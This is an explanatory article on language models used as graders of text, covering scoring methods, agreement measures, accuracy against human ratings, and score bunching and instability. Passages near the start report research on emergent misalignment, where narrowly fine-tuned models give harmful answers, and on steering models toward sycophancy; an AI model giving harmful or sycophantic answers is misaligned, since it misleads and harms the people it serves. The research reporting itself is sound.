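# Language models as graders of text: biases, accuracy limits and comparison with supervised probes

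## What does it mean for a language model to grade a text?

A language model is a program that computes, from the text so far, how likely each possible next piece of text is. To use one as a grader, researchers give it a text with an instruction, such as to rate the toxicity of a sentence from 1 to 7, and treat the resulting number as they would a person's rating. This practice is usually called LLM-as-a-judge, and a model in this role is a *judge*. To evaluate a judge, researchers compare its scores with a *human reference*, which is a set of labels from people, often averaged over several raters.

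Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, relies heavily on judges. In 2025 Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which a model given extra training on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Measuring this requires someone to decide which answers are harmful, often among thousands. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, put eight harmless questions to their models, sampled 50 answers to each, and had GPT-4o-mini score every answer from 0 to 100 on alignment with human values (0 is totally misaligned, 100 totally aligned) and, separately, on coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps gibberish out of the count.

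Other studies change the scale, the cut-offs or the prompt. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, reverse the scale, so that a high score means misalignment, and set the cut-off at 70. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) keeps the cut-offs of 30 and 50 but uses a much shorter prompt, without the special replies that Rao and colleagues allow for refusals and stray code. A score of 30 may therefore not mean the same thing under the two prompts.

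### Labels, properties and quality

Labels can be nominal, ordinal or continuous, and the kind limits which calculations make sense. Nominal labels are categories without an order, like the topic of a speech. Ordinal labels have an order, but the steps between them need not be equal. For example, a sentence rated 6 for toxicity is worse than one rated 5, but the gap between them may differ from the gap between 1 and 2. Continuous labels are positions on a line where distances are meaningful. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the emotional intensity of a speech as an example of a property that naturally forms a continuum.

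In practice, researchers convert grades from one kind to another. A single person's rating from 1 to 7 is ordinal, but the average of nine such ratings might be 3.4, and most researchers then treat it as continuous. The misalignment studies do the reverse and convert a score from 0 to 100 into a yes or no. Alignment scores of 2 and 29 then get the same label, and a score of 31 gets the other.

Grading a text for a property also differs from grading an answer for quality, and a judge that does well at one may do badly at the other. A rater can often judge toxicity from the sentence alone, but judging quality requires knowing the question and frequently the right answer. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, gave judges the original instruction along with each response and asked for one score from 0 to 100 covering correctness, instruction following, completeness,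 clarity and writing constraints. Rao and colleagues did nearly the opposite in their coherence prompt, telling the judge that a completely wrong answer can still score 100.

### Pointwise, pairwise and rubrics

In *pointwise scoring*, the judge reads one text and scores it on a stated scale. In *pairwise comparison*, it reads two texts and picks the one with more of the property. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that mark mathematical solutions, associates pairwise comparison with collecting preferences and pointwise scoring with uses that need an absolute level, such as grades.

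Many pairwise choices can still produce a scale. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each text $i$ a hidden strength $z_i$ and assumes that text $i$ beats text $j$ with probability

$$P(i > j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i} + e^{z_j}}.$$

A fitting procedure then finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. Adding the same constant to every $z$ changes none of these probabilities, so the comparisons fix the distances between texts but not the level of the whole set. Pairwise comparison also requires many more prompts than pointwise grading. A hundred texts need 100 pointwise prompts but form 4,950 pairs, which take 9,900 prompts if the judge compares each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. Licht and colleagues point out that using only a sample of the pairs reduces this number.

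A rubric is a written set of criteria, often with a description of what each score means. Tiwari's rubric describes five bands, from 0–20 up to 81–100. Rubrics can be used both to score a single answer and to compare two. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) uses the same kind of criteria to produce scores from 1 to 5 and choices between two answers. Rubrics can also introduce bias. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that a rubric with a list of score options is in effect a multiple-choice question, and that judges tend to favour options at particular positions in the list.

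### From prompt to score

Before the model can process a prompt, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write the work of one layer, leaving out a normalisation step, as two additions:

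$$h' = h + \text{attention}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h').$$

Here $h$ holds the vectors that enter the layer. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP, a small neural network, then transforms the vector at each position. The vectors the model computes along the way are its *activations*.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. If the prompt ends with an instruction to give only a number, much of the probability should fall on number tokens. If the instruction is to explain first, the model writes the explanation one token at a time, and the probabilities for the score then depend on the explanation too.

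One number still has to come out of all this. The simplest method is to take the score token with the highest probability, the *modal score*. Sampling a token at random according to the probabilities is another option, and it can give a different score on each run. Researchers with access to the probabilities can also compute the *expected score*, the average of all scores on the scale weighted by their probabilities:

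$$\text{expected score} = \frac{\sum_{s} s \cdot P(s)}{\sum_{s} P(s)}.$$

Suppose a judge gives probability 0.40 to the token "5", 0.35 to "6", 0.15 to "7" and 0.10 to tokens that are not scores. The modal score is 5. The expected score is (2.00 + 2.10 + 1.05) / 0.90, or about 5.7. The two methods can rank two texts differently, or one can produce a tie where the other does not. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) illustrates such a tie with two answers that both have a modal score of 5 but have expected scores of 3.84 and 3.31.

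The trait scores in recent work on AI personas are expected scores. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) alters a model's activations so that the model shows a trait such as sycophancy to a chosen degree, which requires a fine-grained measure of the trait. Its scoring method follows *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4.1-mini reads a question and an answer and produces a single token. The researchers take the 20 most likely tokens, keep those that are whole numbers from 0 to 100, and average these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If the numbers hold less than a quarter of the total probability, the researchers record the score as missing. For a cross-check with three other judges, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, they use the number that each judge wrote. The paper reports both kinds of result as scores from 0 to 100, although they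 come from different procedures.

The choice of scale also depends on how the model tokenises numbers. Izawa and colleagues can use a scale of 0 to 100 because OpenAI's tokeniser represents each of those numbers as a single token. Some other models split a two-digit number into two tokens, so Licht and colleagues use a scale of 1 to 9.

A *probe* is a small supervised model, usually linear, that predicts the label from the language model's activations, without using a score token. It is trained on human-labelled texts while the language model stays unchanged, whereas a judge can start with only a prompt.

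### Measures of agreement

Here $h_i$ is the human reference for text $i$, $j_i$ is the judge's score for it, and $n$ is the number of texts. The same measures apply to a probe if its predictions replace $j_i$.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, from −1 to +1. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it reaches +1 whenever the judge puts the texts in the same order as the humans, even if the gaps between scores differ. This makes it the natural choice for ordinal labels. Both correlations depend on how much the texts in the test differ. A judge can look poor simply because the texts are nearly alike, so *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, treats agreement within a narrow band of scores as uninformative.

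Error measures stay in the units of the scale:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |j_i - h_i|, \quad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (j_i - h_i)^2}, \quad \text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (j_i - h_i).$$

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of a miss. Root mean squared error (RMSE) gives large misses extra weight, so if a judge misses one text by 5 points and scores four others exactly, the MAE is 1 but the RMSE is 2.2. Signed bias measures the judge's overall harshness or leniency, because misses in opposite directions cancel. It is most useful next to the MAE. Tiwari measured an MAE of 27.71 and a bias of +23.04 for LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from 2024, so most of its error came from scoring too high.

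Some agreement is luck, and the next two measures correct for it. Cohen's kappa, which *Reliability without Validity* (2026) uses as its main measure for judges, is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ the share to expect by chance. Plain kappa treats a near miss as a complete miss. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is the version for ordered scales, and it penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

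$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average squared difference between judge and human scores on the same text, and $D_e$ is the average after pairing every judge score with every human score. Krippendorff's alpha has the same form but estimates chance disagreement from all the ratings pooled together. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it has separate versions for nominal, ordinal and continuous labels. Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a misinformation benchmark, follows the usual convention that an alpha of 0.800 or more is reliable and 0.667 is enough for tentative conclusions.

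The remaining two measures are pairwise accuracy and AUROC. Pairwise accuracy is the share of text pairs in which the judge favours the same text as the humans. Studies treat ties differently. Wang and colleagues give a tie half a point, while *Graph-Structured Rubrics* counts it as an error. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies when the human label is yes or no. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" text, with ties counting half, so random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

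### Five texts, each two points too high

Suppose people rate the toxicity of five sentences, on a scale of 1 to 7, as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A judge rates the same sentences 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. It orders the sentences perfectly but scores each one two points too high. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a useless judge that gives every sentence a 3.

| Measure | Two points too high | Always 3 |
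|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | undefined |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | undefined |
| Pairwise accuracy (ties count half) | 100% | 50% |
| AUROC (human ratings of 4 and 5 count as toxic) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mean absolute error | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| Root mean squared error | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Signed bias | +2.00 | 0.00 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (ordinal) | 0.41 | 0.10 |

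Both correlations, pairwise accuracy and AUROC don't reflect the problem at all. The three error measures do, and because MAE and bias are equal, they also show that every error is in the same direction. QWK drops to 1 − 4/8 = 0.50, because the squared difference is 4 on each text and averages 8 over all possible pairings. Alpha falls well below the threshold for even tentative conclusions.

On MAE alone, however, a grader that stays near the middle of the scale can beat a more informative one, because it never misses by much even though its marks don't show which texts are better. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which other measures also hide a grader's failure. Five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 marks, but a marker gives them 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12. The average and spread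 are correct and the signed bias is zero, but the Spearman correlation is −1.

The constant shift is the easiest of these faults to fix, since a few human labels would reveal it and subtracting 2 would remove it. But it preserves the order of the sentences only when the scale has room for the higher scores. If the sentences had deserved 5, 6 and 7, the judge would have given all three a 7, the highest score on the scale.

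A shift in the judge's scores distorts the results when a study applies a fixed cut-off. If a score of 4 or more means toxic, people flag two of the five sentences and the judge flags four, so the measured rate of toxicity doubles while the AUROC stays perfect. The misalignment studies use such cut-offs. Bakman and colleagues tried cut-offs from 50 to 90 and found that the misalignment rates varied, but the pattern of change from before to after training persisted. Their comparisons are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

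Human checks on a judge can also miss scores that are consistently too high or too low. Izawa and colleagues showed three people 60 pairs of answers. In each pair, the judge had scored one answer above 80 for a trait and the other between 10 and 30. People picked the same answer as the judge 92.8% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge can distinguish a strong trait from a weak one, but a judge that scored every answer ten points too high could have ranked the pairs the same way.

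## How closely do judges match human ratings today?

On short, clearly worded sentences, current judges differ from the average human rating by about half a point on a 7-point scale. They match human ratings much less closely on student essays and online comments, and for some properties a judge's score is a poor predictor of how people would rate an individual text.

### Sentiment and toxicity in short sentences

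The most favourable results come from a recent paper, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), which tested ten reasoning models, meaning models that work through a task in text before they answer. They included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and smaller models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.8 27B. Another language model, Grok 4.1, wrote the test sentences at varying levels of sentiment or toxicity. The researchers set some aside as examples for the prompts, which left 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Ten people rated each sentiment sentence from 1 to 7, and 15 people rated each toxicity sentence. The average of their ratings is the human reference.

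Each model scored every sentence in 12 ways, combining four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100) with three prompts. Across all the models, this made 120 judge designs for each property. The shortest prompt contained only the task and the scale. The middle prompt added instructions and three scored examples, and the longest also included an explanation of each score, a procedure and more examples. The researchers converted all the scores to the 1 to 7 scale before comparing them with the human reference.

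The average size of a design's bias was 0.11 points, with 0.07 for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity. Only 7% of the designs had a bias above 0.3 points. The mean absolute error (MAE), in which opposite errors do not cancel, was several times larger, at 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity. A typical judge therefore gets the average toxicity of a large set of sentences nearly right, but its ratings of individual sentences are off by more than half a point on average.

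Some of that error comes from rounding. The human average for a sentence might be 3.4, but a judge on the 1 to 7 scale has to answer 3 or 4. If the human averages fall evenly between the whole numbers, even perfect rounding gives an average error of 0.25 points. The MAE was lower on the finer 0 to 100 scale than on the 1 to 7 scale, at 0.33 versus 0.41 for sentiment and 0.54 versus 0.61 for toxicity.

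The judges also did better than older tools for the same tasks. VADER and TextBlob, which estimate sentiment from word lists and rules, had almost no bias (0.05 and 0.02 points), but their ratings were off by an average of 1.18 and 1.46 points. Detoxify and Google's Perspective API, two toxicity classifiers trained on human labels, rated sentences 1.03 and 0.82 points too low on average, with MAEs of 1.31 and 0.97. Some of Perspective's error may come from the way the researchers converted its output, which is the probability that a text is toxic, not a severity score. They stretched that probability to a scale from 1 to 7.

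### The effect of the scale, the prompt and the model

Much of the judges' bias on toxicity came from the −3 to 3 scale, where they rated sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average. The average size of the bias on the other three scales was between 0.10 and 0.13. The likely reason is that 0 looks like the natural score for a harmless sentence on a scale with negative numbers. The correct score is −3, while 0 is the midpoint and converts to a 4 on the 1 to 7 scale. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest bias in the study, 0.76 points, on this scale with the shortest prompt. Its toxicity bias on the other three scales averaged only 0.06.

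Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, found the same problem with real comments from news sites. They had five current models, at their lowest reasoning settings, score 5,000 comments on 16 scales, and divided each scale into equal thirds. When a scale allowed decimals, the models placed 47% to 52% of the comments in the most toxic third if the scale was centred on zero, but only 12% to 22% if it had no negative numbers.

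Longer prompts reduced the errors that Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured for toxicity. The average bias fell from 0.21 points with the shortest prompt to 0.12 with the longest, and the MAE fell from 0.68 to 0.50. Prompt length hardly mattered for sentiment. Jo and colleagues tried a rubric that split toxicity into parts such as insults and threats, but the scores depended on the choice of scale almost as much as before. Unlike Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longer prompts, the rubric had no scored examples, which might explain the different result.

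No model was consistently best. Across the 12 combinations of scale and prompt, five models came first for sentiment and six for toxicity. GLM-5.3 came first for toxicity in four combinations and ninth in two others. The models' average MAEs were close (0.34 to 0.41 for sentiment and 0.56 to 0.71 for toxicity), so a small change in the set-up was enough to reorder them. A ranking of judges based on only one prompt and one scale can easily change under another prompt.

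The direction of each model's bias did stay fairly stable. Some models tend to score too high and others too low, so averaging their scores cancels part of the bias. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged scores from three different models, and let the scale and prompt vary too, the bias was 37% lower for sentiment and 35% lower for toxicity than with a single judge. With one scale and prompt for all three, the reductions were 28% and 19%. These gains are small in absolute terms because the bias was already small (35% of 0.16 points is about 0.06). They are also reductions in average bias, so the error on individual sentences may not shrink by as much.

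All these numbers come from texts that were probably easy to judge. Grok wrote the sentences to show a given level of toxicity or sentiment, so that level is likely to be clearer than in a real comment, where sarcasm or missing context can obscure it. The researchers also left out the most toxic sentences to protect the raters. People now use judges for many properties besides sentiment and toxicity.

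### Emotion, politics and student essays

Results on real texts vary much more. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small or cheap models on 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, a collection of English texts that people rated from 1 to 5 for valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (submissive to dominant). The table shows each model's MAE over all three dimensions and its Pearson correlation with the human averages.

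| Model | MAE | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Qwen3-8B had the smallest error but the weakest correlations. Its errors were small because its scores stayed near the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation only about half that of the human ratings. The human ratings did not vary much either, with standard deviations of 0.48 to 0.68. If they follow a bell curve, giving every sentence the average rating would produce an error of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points, about the same as these judges. The judges' scores carry little information about an individual sentence, especially on arousal and dominance. Larger models may do better.

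Sentiment is easier to judge, even in real texts. In the study by Jo and colleagues, the judges' scores on 5,000 texts from movie reviews had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 to 0.95 with the average rating of 20 people. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) compared models' ratings of tweets about two Supreme Court decisions with the average of three expert ratings. JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of text, reached a correlation of 0.74. GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B both had higher correlations.

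For toxicity in news comments, Jo and colleagues found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.38 between the judges' scores and the human labels, but the way the labels were made may explain some of the disagreement. Each label is the share of raters who called the comment toxic, not how toxic they found it. If all ten raters call a mild insult toxic, the comment gets the highest possible label, but a judge that rates severity should give it a low score. The results for political leaning have a similar weakness. The judges' scores, sorted into left, centre and right, matched the labels poorly to moderately, with a macro-F1 between 0.34 and 0.65. (Macro-F1 averages a score for each category and equals 1 when every label matches.) But the label describes the outlet that published the sentence, and many sentences in a left-leaning newspaper have no political slant.

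Essays are a harder test, because the judge has to assess quality. In 2023, Mizumoto and Eguchi measured a QWK of only 0.39 for a GPT model on essays from an English test. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) evaluated three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The researchers used 153 assignments to pick the best of 27 prompts for each model, then tested the models on the other 608. Including the university's full marking rubric did not improve any model's accuracy, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks out of 100.

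The next table gives the best single-model result at each university. The last column gives the MAE a grader would get by giving every assignment the average mark, roughly estimated from the spread of the human marks.

| University | Spearman | QWK | MAE (marks) | MAE if every mark is the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.67 | 0.61 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| Nottingham | 0.46 | 0.41 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
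| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.43 | 0.33 | 8.3 | 8.9 |

An error of 5 marks out of 100 is larger than it sounds because most British degree marks fall between 50 and 80. At Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan, the best judge barely beat the constant mark, even though the chosen prompts included how common each grade was. Corsi and colleagues cite an older study of British psychology degrees in which correlations between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory courses. Only the Cambridge result falls within that range.

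The models' marks stayed too close to 61. Where human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by about 3 on average. Assignments with a human mark below 50 got almost 12 marks too many, and first-class assignments (70 or above) got almost 12 too few. Some of this would happen even with an ideal judge. Each assignment has only one official mark, and an unusually high or low mark is partly luck, so a more accurate mark would tend to be closer to the middle. But luck can't explain the weak rank correlations at two of the universities unless the human marks are very unreliable.

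Averaging the three models did not reliably beat the best single one. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with 19% if their errors had been independent. The conflict with the sentence study is smaller than it seems, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared an average with a typical judge and measured bias, while Corsi and colleagues compared it with the best judge at each university and measured agreement. The average came close to the best model at every university, and the best model differed from one university to the next. Averaging therefore reduces the risk of choosing a poor model, but it cannot remove errors that all the models share.

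### Choices between answers and yes-or-no verdicts

Judges became popular largely because of their results in picking the better of two chatbot answers. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people on this choice as often as people agreed with each other. Two large studies from 2026 reached more sceptical conclusions, but most of their evidence is also about choosing between answers, so it does not directly show how well judges score on a scale.

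*Reliability without Validity* covers 21 judges, three benchmarks (standard sets of test items) and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, the judges matched the human choice on 79% to 85% of the pairs for which people had a preference. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was much lower, between 0.38 and 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because 85% agreement with three equally likely outcomes (first answer, second answer or tie) would still give a kappa of about 0.78. The percentages exclude pairs that people called a tie, and kappa probably includes them, so much of the gap may come from ties that the judges failed to recognise.

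Judges' rankings also depend on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which has 350 items labeled for objective correctness in areas such as mathematics and coding. Kappa on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, a far wider spread than on MT-Bench.

A judge can be consistent but wrong, so repeating a test can't establish that the judge is accurate. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when researchers repeated the test, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But when it saw every pair in both orders, it favored the same position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would be near 50%. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning to keep the comparison fair, so the same models might do better in normal use.

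Replacing a judge with a larger or newer model does not always improve its grading either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. In 18 tests between neighbouring models, the only clear gains came from moving from the 1.7 to the 4 billion parameter Qwen3 model, on two datasets. On one of these, a deliberately tricky set called LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Two model families are too few to show that upgrades rarely help, but researchers who switch judges halfway through a study should not assume that the scores remain comparable.

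One of the four datasets does use a scale, but with only three levels. It has 200 answers to technical questions, each labeled by humans. GLM-5.1, the best judge, matched the human label on 68% of them. The smallest Qwen3 model matched 59.5% and the largest only 53%, though with so few answers the drop could be chance. The labels are also noisy. The human benchmark had a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the best judge.

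Yang and colleagues also found that taking a majority of five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model made nearly the same mistakes each time. Combining votes from different models helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent, which is consistent with the shared errors seen in essay marking.

Judges do better when the task is a simple yes-or-no question with clear criteria. Denney and DiGiuseppe had models decide whether a tweet was relevant to content moderation, and GPT-6 Luna matched trained annotators on 91% of tweets from 2021 and 84% from 2023. These figures somewhat overstate the model's accuracy because they exclude tweets on which the two annotators disagreed.

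The highest accuracy comes from a second experiment by Vaugrante and Hagendorff. They gave their ten models 600 very difficult exam questions, the correct answers, and responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked the models to judge whether each response was right. The judges were correct 96.5% of the time, but this number is partly circular because the researchers took the judges' own near-unanimous verdict as the truth for 553 of the 600 items. Accuracy was 64% on the other 47 items, which divided the judges most and which the researchers resolved by hand.

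The prompts had little effect on accuracy in this experiment, but they changed the type of error. With the shortest prompt, 81% of the mistakes were wrong responses that the judge accepted. With the longest prompt, that share fell to 52%. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore produce quite different pass rates for the same model.

### Why the results differ so much

How closely models match human ratings depends a lot on the property being rated. In the sentence study, the same ten models made larger errors on toxicity than on sentiment, and people also agreed less about toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68, compared with 0.86 for sentiment). Properties are also harder to rate when no obvious words mark them. Inoshita and colleagues also tested their models on Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels. The correlation with human labels was above 0.6 for gratitude, which people usually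 express with a word like "thanks", and below 0.2 for realisation, which a reader has to work out from the context.

These studies cannot establish how much the realism of the texts matters, because none of them used the same judges and rating procedure on both artificial and real texts. The sentiment results on movie reviews show that judges can do very well on real writing. Student assignments are also real, but they differ from Grok's sentences in length, in the expertise needed to judge them and in the human reference, which is a single official mark instead of the average of 10 or 15 ratings. A single mark is noisier, which alone lowers the agreement that any judge can reach.

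The studies also emphasise different measures. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's figure of 0.11 points describes the average over hundreds of sentences. It is the right measure for comparing the overall toxicity of two chatbots, provided the judge makes similar errors on both. For deciding whether to remove a particular comment or what mark to give a particular student, the error on individual texts matters instead. The two measures can rank judges differently. At Manchester Metropolitan, Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest bias of the three models (−1.8 marks) but the largest average error (8.6 marks).

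## Why do scores bunch together and change between runs, and what fixes it?

Judges tend to use only a few of the scores on a scale, so they often give different texts the same score. They can also score the same text differently when researchers repeat the prompt. These problems arise partly because researchers usually keep only one number from each answer. Using the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible score removes many of the ties and most of the variation between runs. This works less well when a judge puts nearly all the probability on one score.

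### Scores that pile up on a few values

*Heaping* means that scores concentrate on a few values of the scale. When Licht and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to rate the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, it gave most of them a 1 or an 8. Other models gave mostly other numbers for the same texts, so these distributions can't all be right. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares judges with workers' ratings, describes a Llama judge that gave almost everything an 8.

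A finer scale helps less than its length suggests. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three recent judges score 15,406 chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 scores, and between 75% and 99.6% of the scores they gave were multiples of five. To measure how much detail the scale offered, the researchers calculated how often two randomly chosen answers got the same score. A chance of one in seven, for example, makes a scale equivalent to one with seven equally used levels. By this measure, the 0 to 100 scale was equivalent to 7 to 10 levels and a 1 to 5 scale to 3 to 4. The longer scale therefore offered two to three times as much detail, although it has about twenty times as many scores.

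Some judges use even fewer of the available scores. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 15 Thai bar-exam essays on a scale that allowed half points, but gave each one either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written explanations were still coherent legal analyses. It seems to have made a pass-or-fail decision and then attached a number to it.

Heaping also varies between models. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), Qwen3 judges scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems mostly near 10 out of 10, while GPT-OSS judges used much of the range. Identical scores aren't always a fault, since a set of mostly correct answers should get mostly top marks, but there is no reason for the quality of 15,406 answers to fall on multiples of five.

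### Why judges favour certain numbers

One proposed cause is that some numbers are much more common than others in training text. Licht and colleagues point out that "25 percent" appears about 5 million times in Dolma, a public collection of such text, compared with about 1 million for "24 percent" or "26 percent". This fits the preference for multiples of five, but it is only a correlation, and it doesn't explain why a judge would choose 1 and 8 on a scale of 1 to 9.

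Other evidence suggests that frequency matters, but that its effect differs between models. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tested whether models' probabilities match those implied by numbers in the prompt. Larger differences in frequency between the numbers were associated with worse results in models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions), but with better results in instruction-tuned models. The task was not grading, and the researchers estimated the frequencies from Dolma, a public text corpus, because the models' training data is not public.

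Instruction tuning may be a second cause of bunching. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) compared 15 pairs of models, before and after tuning, by measuring the probability of every possible answer to a request for a random number. Tuning made the probabilities less even in all 15 pairs. The tuned models also avoided round numbers and almost never chose multiples of 10. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that every model it tested preferred 7 when asked for a random number from 1 to 10.

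Tuned models favour round numbers when grading, but numbers that look random when asked for a random number. A general advantage for common numbers doesn't explain this difference, because the models should then favour round numbers in both tasks. The models may be reproducing the numbers people typically give in each situation, but none of these studies tests that directly.

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that language models tend to give familiar numbers as scores regardless of the text. GPT-5-mini scored the same answers on different scales, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. On a scale of 0 to 5, it gave the top score in 78.9% of cases. On a scale of 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which it gave in 58.5% of cases. A score of 7.0 on that scale converts to 80 on a 0 to 100 scale, so many answers lost 20 points because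 of the scale alone. A scale of 1.3 to 2.04 distorted scores much less, because the model often answered 2.0, which is close to the maximum.

On a scale of 3.7 to 4.7, however, the most common score was 4.6, so roundness doesn't fully explain the bunching. The researchers don't identify the mechanism.

Telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer partly fixed the problem. On a mathematics benchmark, 64.8% of scores shifted by more than 10 points out of 100 between the 0 to 5 and 6.2 to 7.2 scales without this instruction, and only 3.2% did with it. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. Listing every permitted score helped less on both benchmarks. Few researchers would choose a scale as odd as 6.2 to 7.2, and scores shifted far less between ordinary scales. Just 6.6% of Arena-Hard scores moved by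 more than 10 points between 0 to 5 and 0 to 100.

### Scores that change between runs

Heaping describes scores across many texts. A separate fault is that a judge may give one text different scores on different runs. The main cause is sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it affects the result. If $P(s)$ is the probability of score $s$ at temperature 1, the probability at temperature $T$ is

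$$P_T(s) = \frac{P(s)^{1/T}}{\sum_k P(k)^{1/T}}.$$

Lowering the temperature makes likely scores more likely. If a judge gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 0.69 and 0.31. At temperature zero, software always picks the most likely token.

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how consistently 12 judges scored the same answer. Each judge scored the answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times per answer, at temperature 0.7. For the steadiest judges, including Qwen2.5 70B, 70% to 80% of scores matched the judge's most frequent score for that answer. The match rate was only 40% to 50% for Llama 8B and Prometheus-v2 7B, a model trained specifically for judging. Ten random picks from 1 to 5 would match their own most frequent value about 38% of the time.

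*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between three runs of the same judge, testing Llama 3.1 70B, a DeepSeek-R1 model and Qwen3-32B. When the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, the DeepSeek and Qwen models were fairly consistent on coherence and factual consistency, but all three were very inconsistent on fluency. Alpha can be low simply because nearly every text gets the same score, so it may overstate the inconsistency on fluency.

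The judges were also inconsistent on tasks without a scale. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 when they decided whether a summary contradicted its source, and from 0.27 to 0.56 when they chose between two chatbot conversations. On the second task, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on all three runs in 61.3% of cases.

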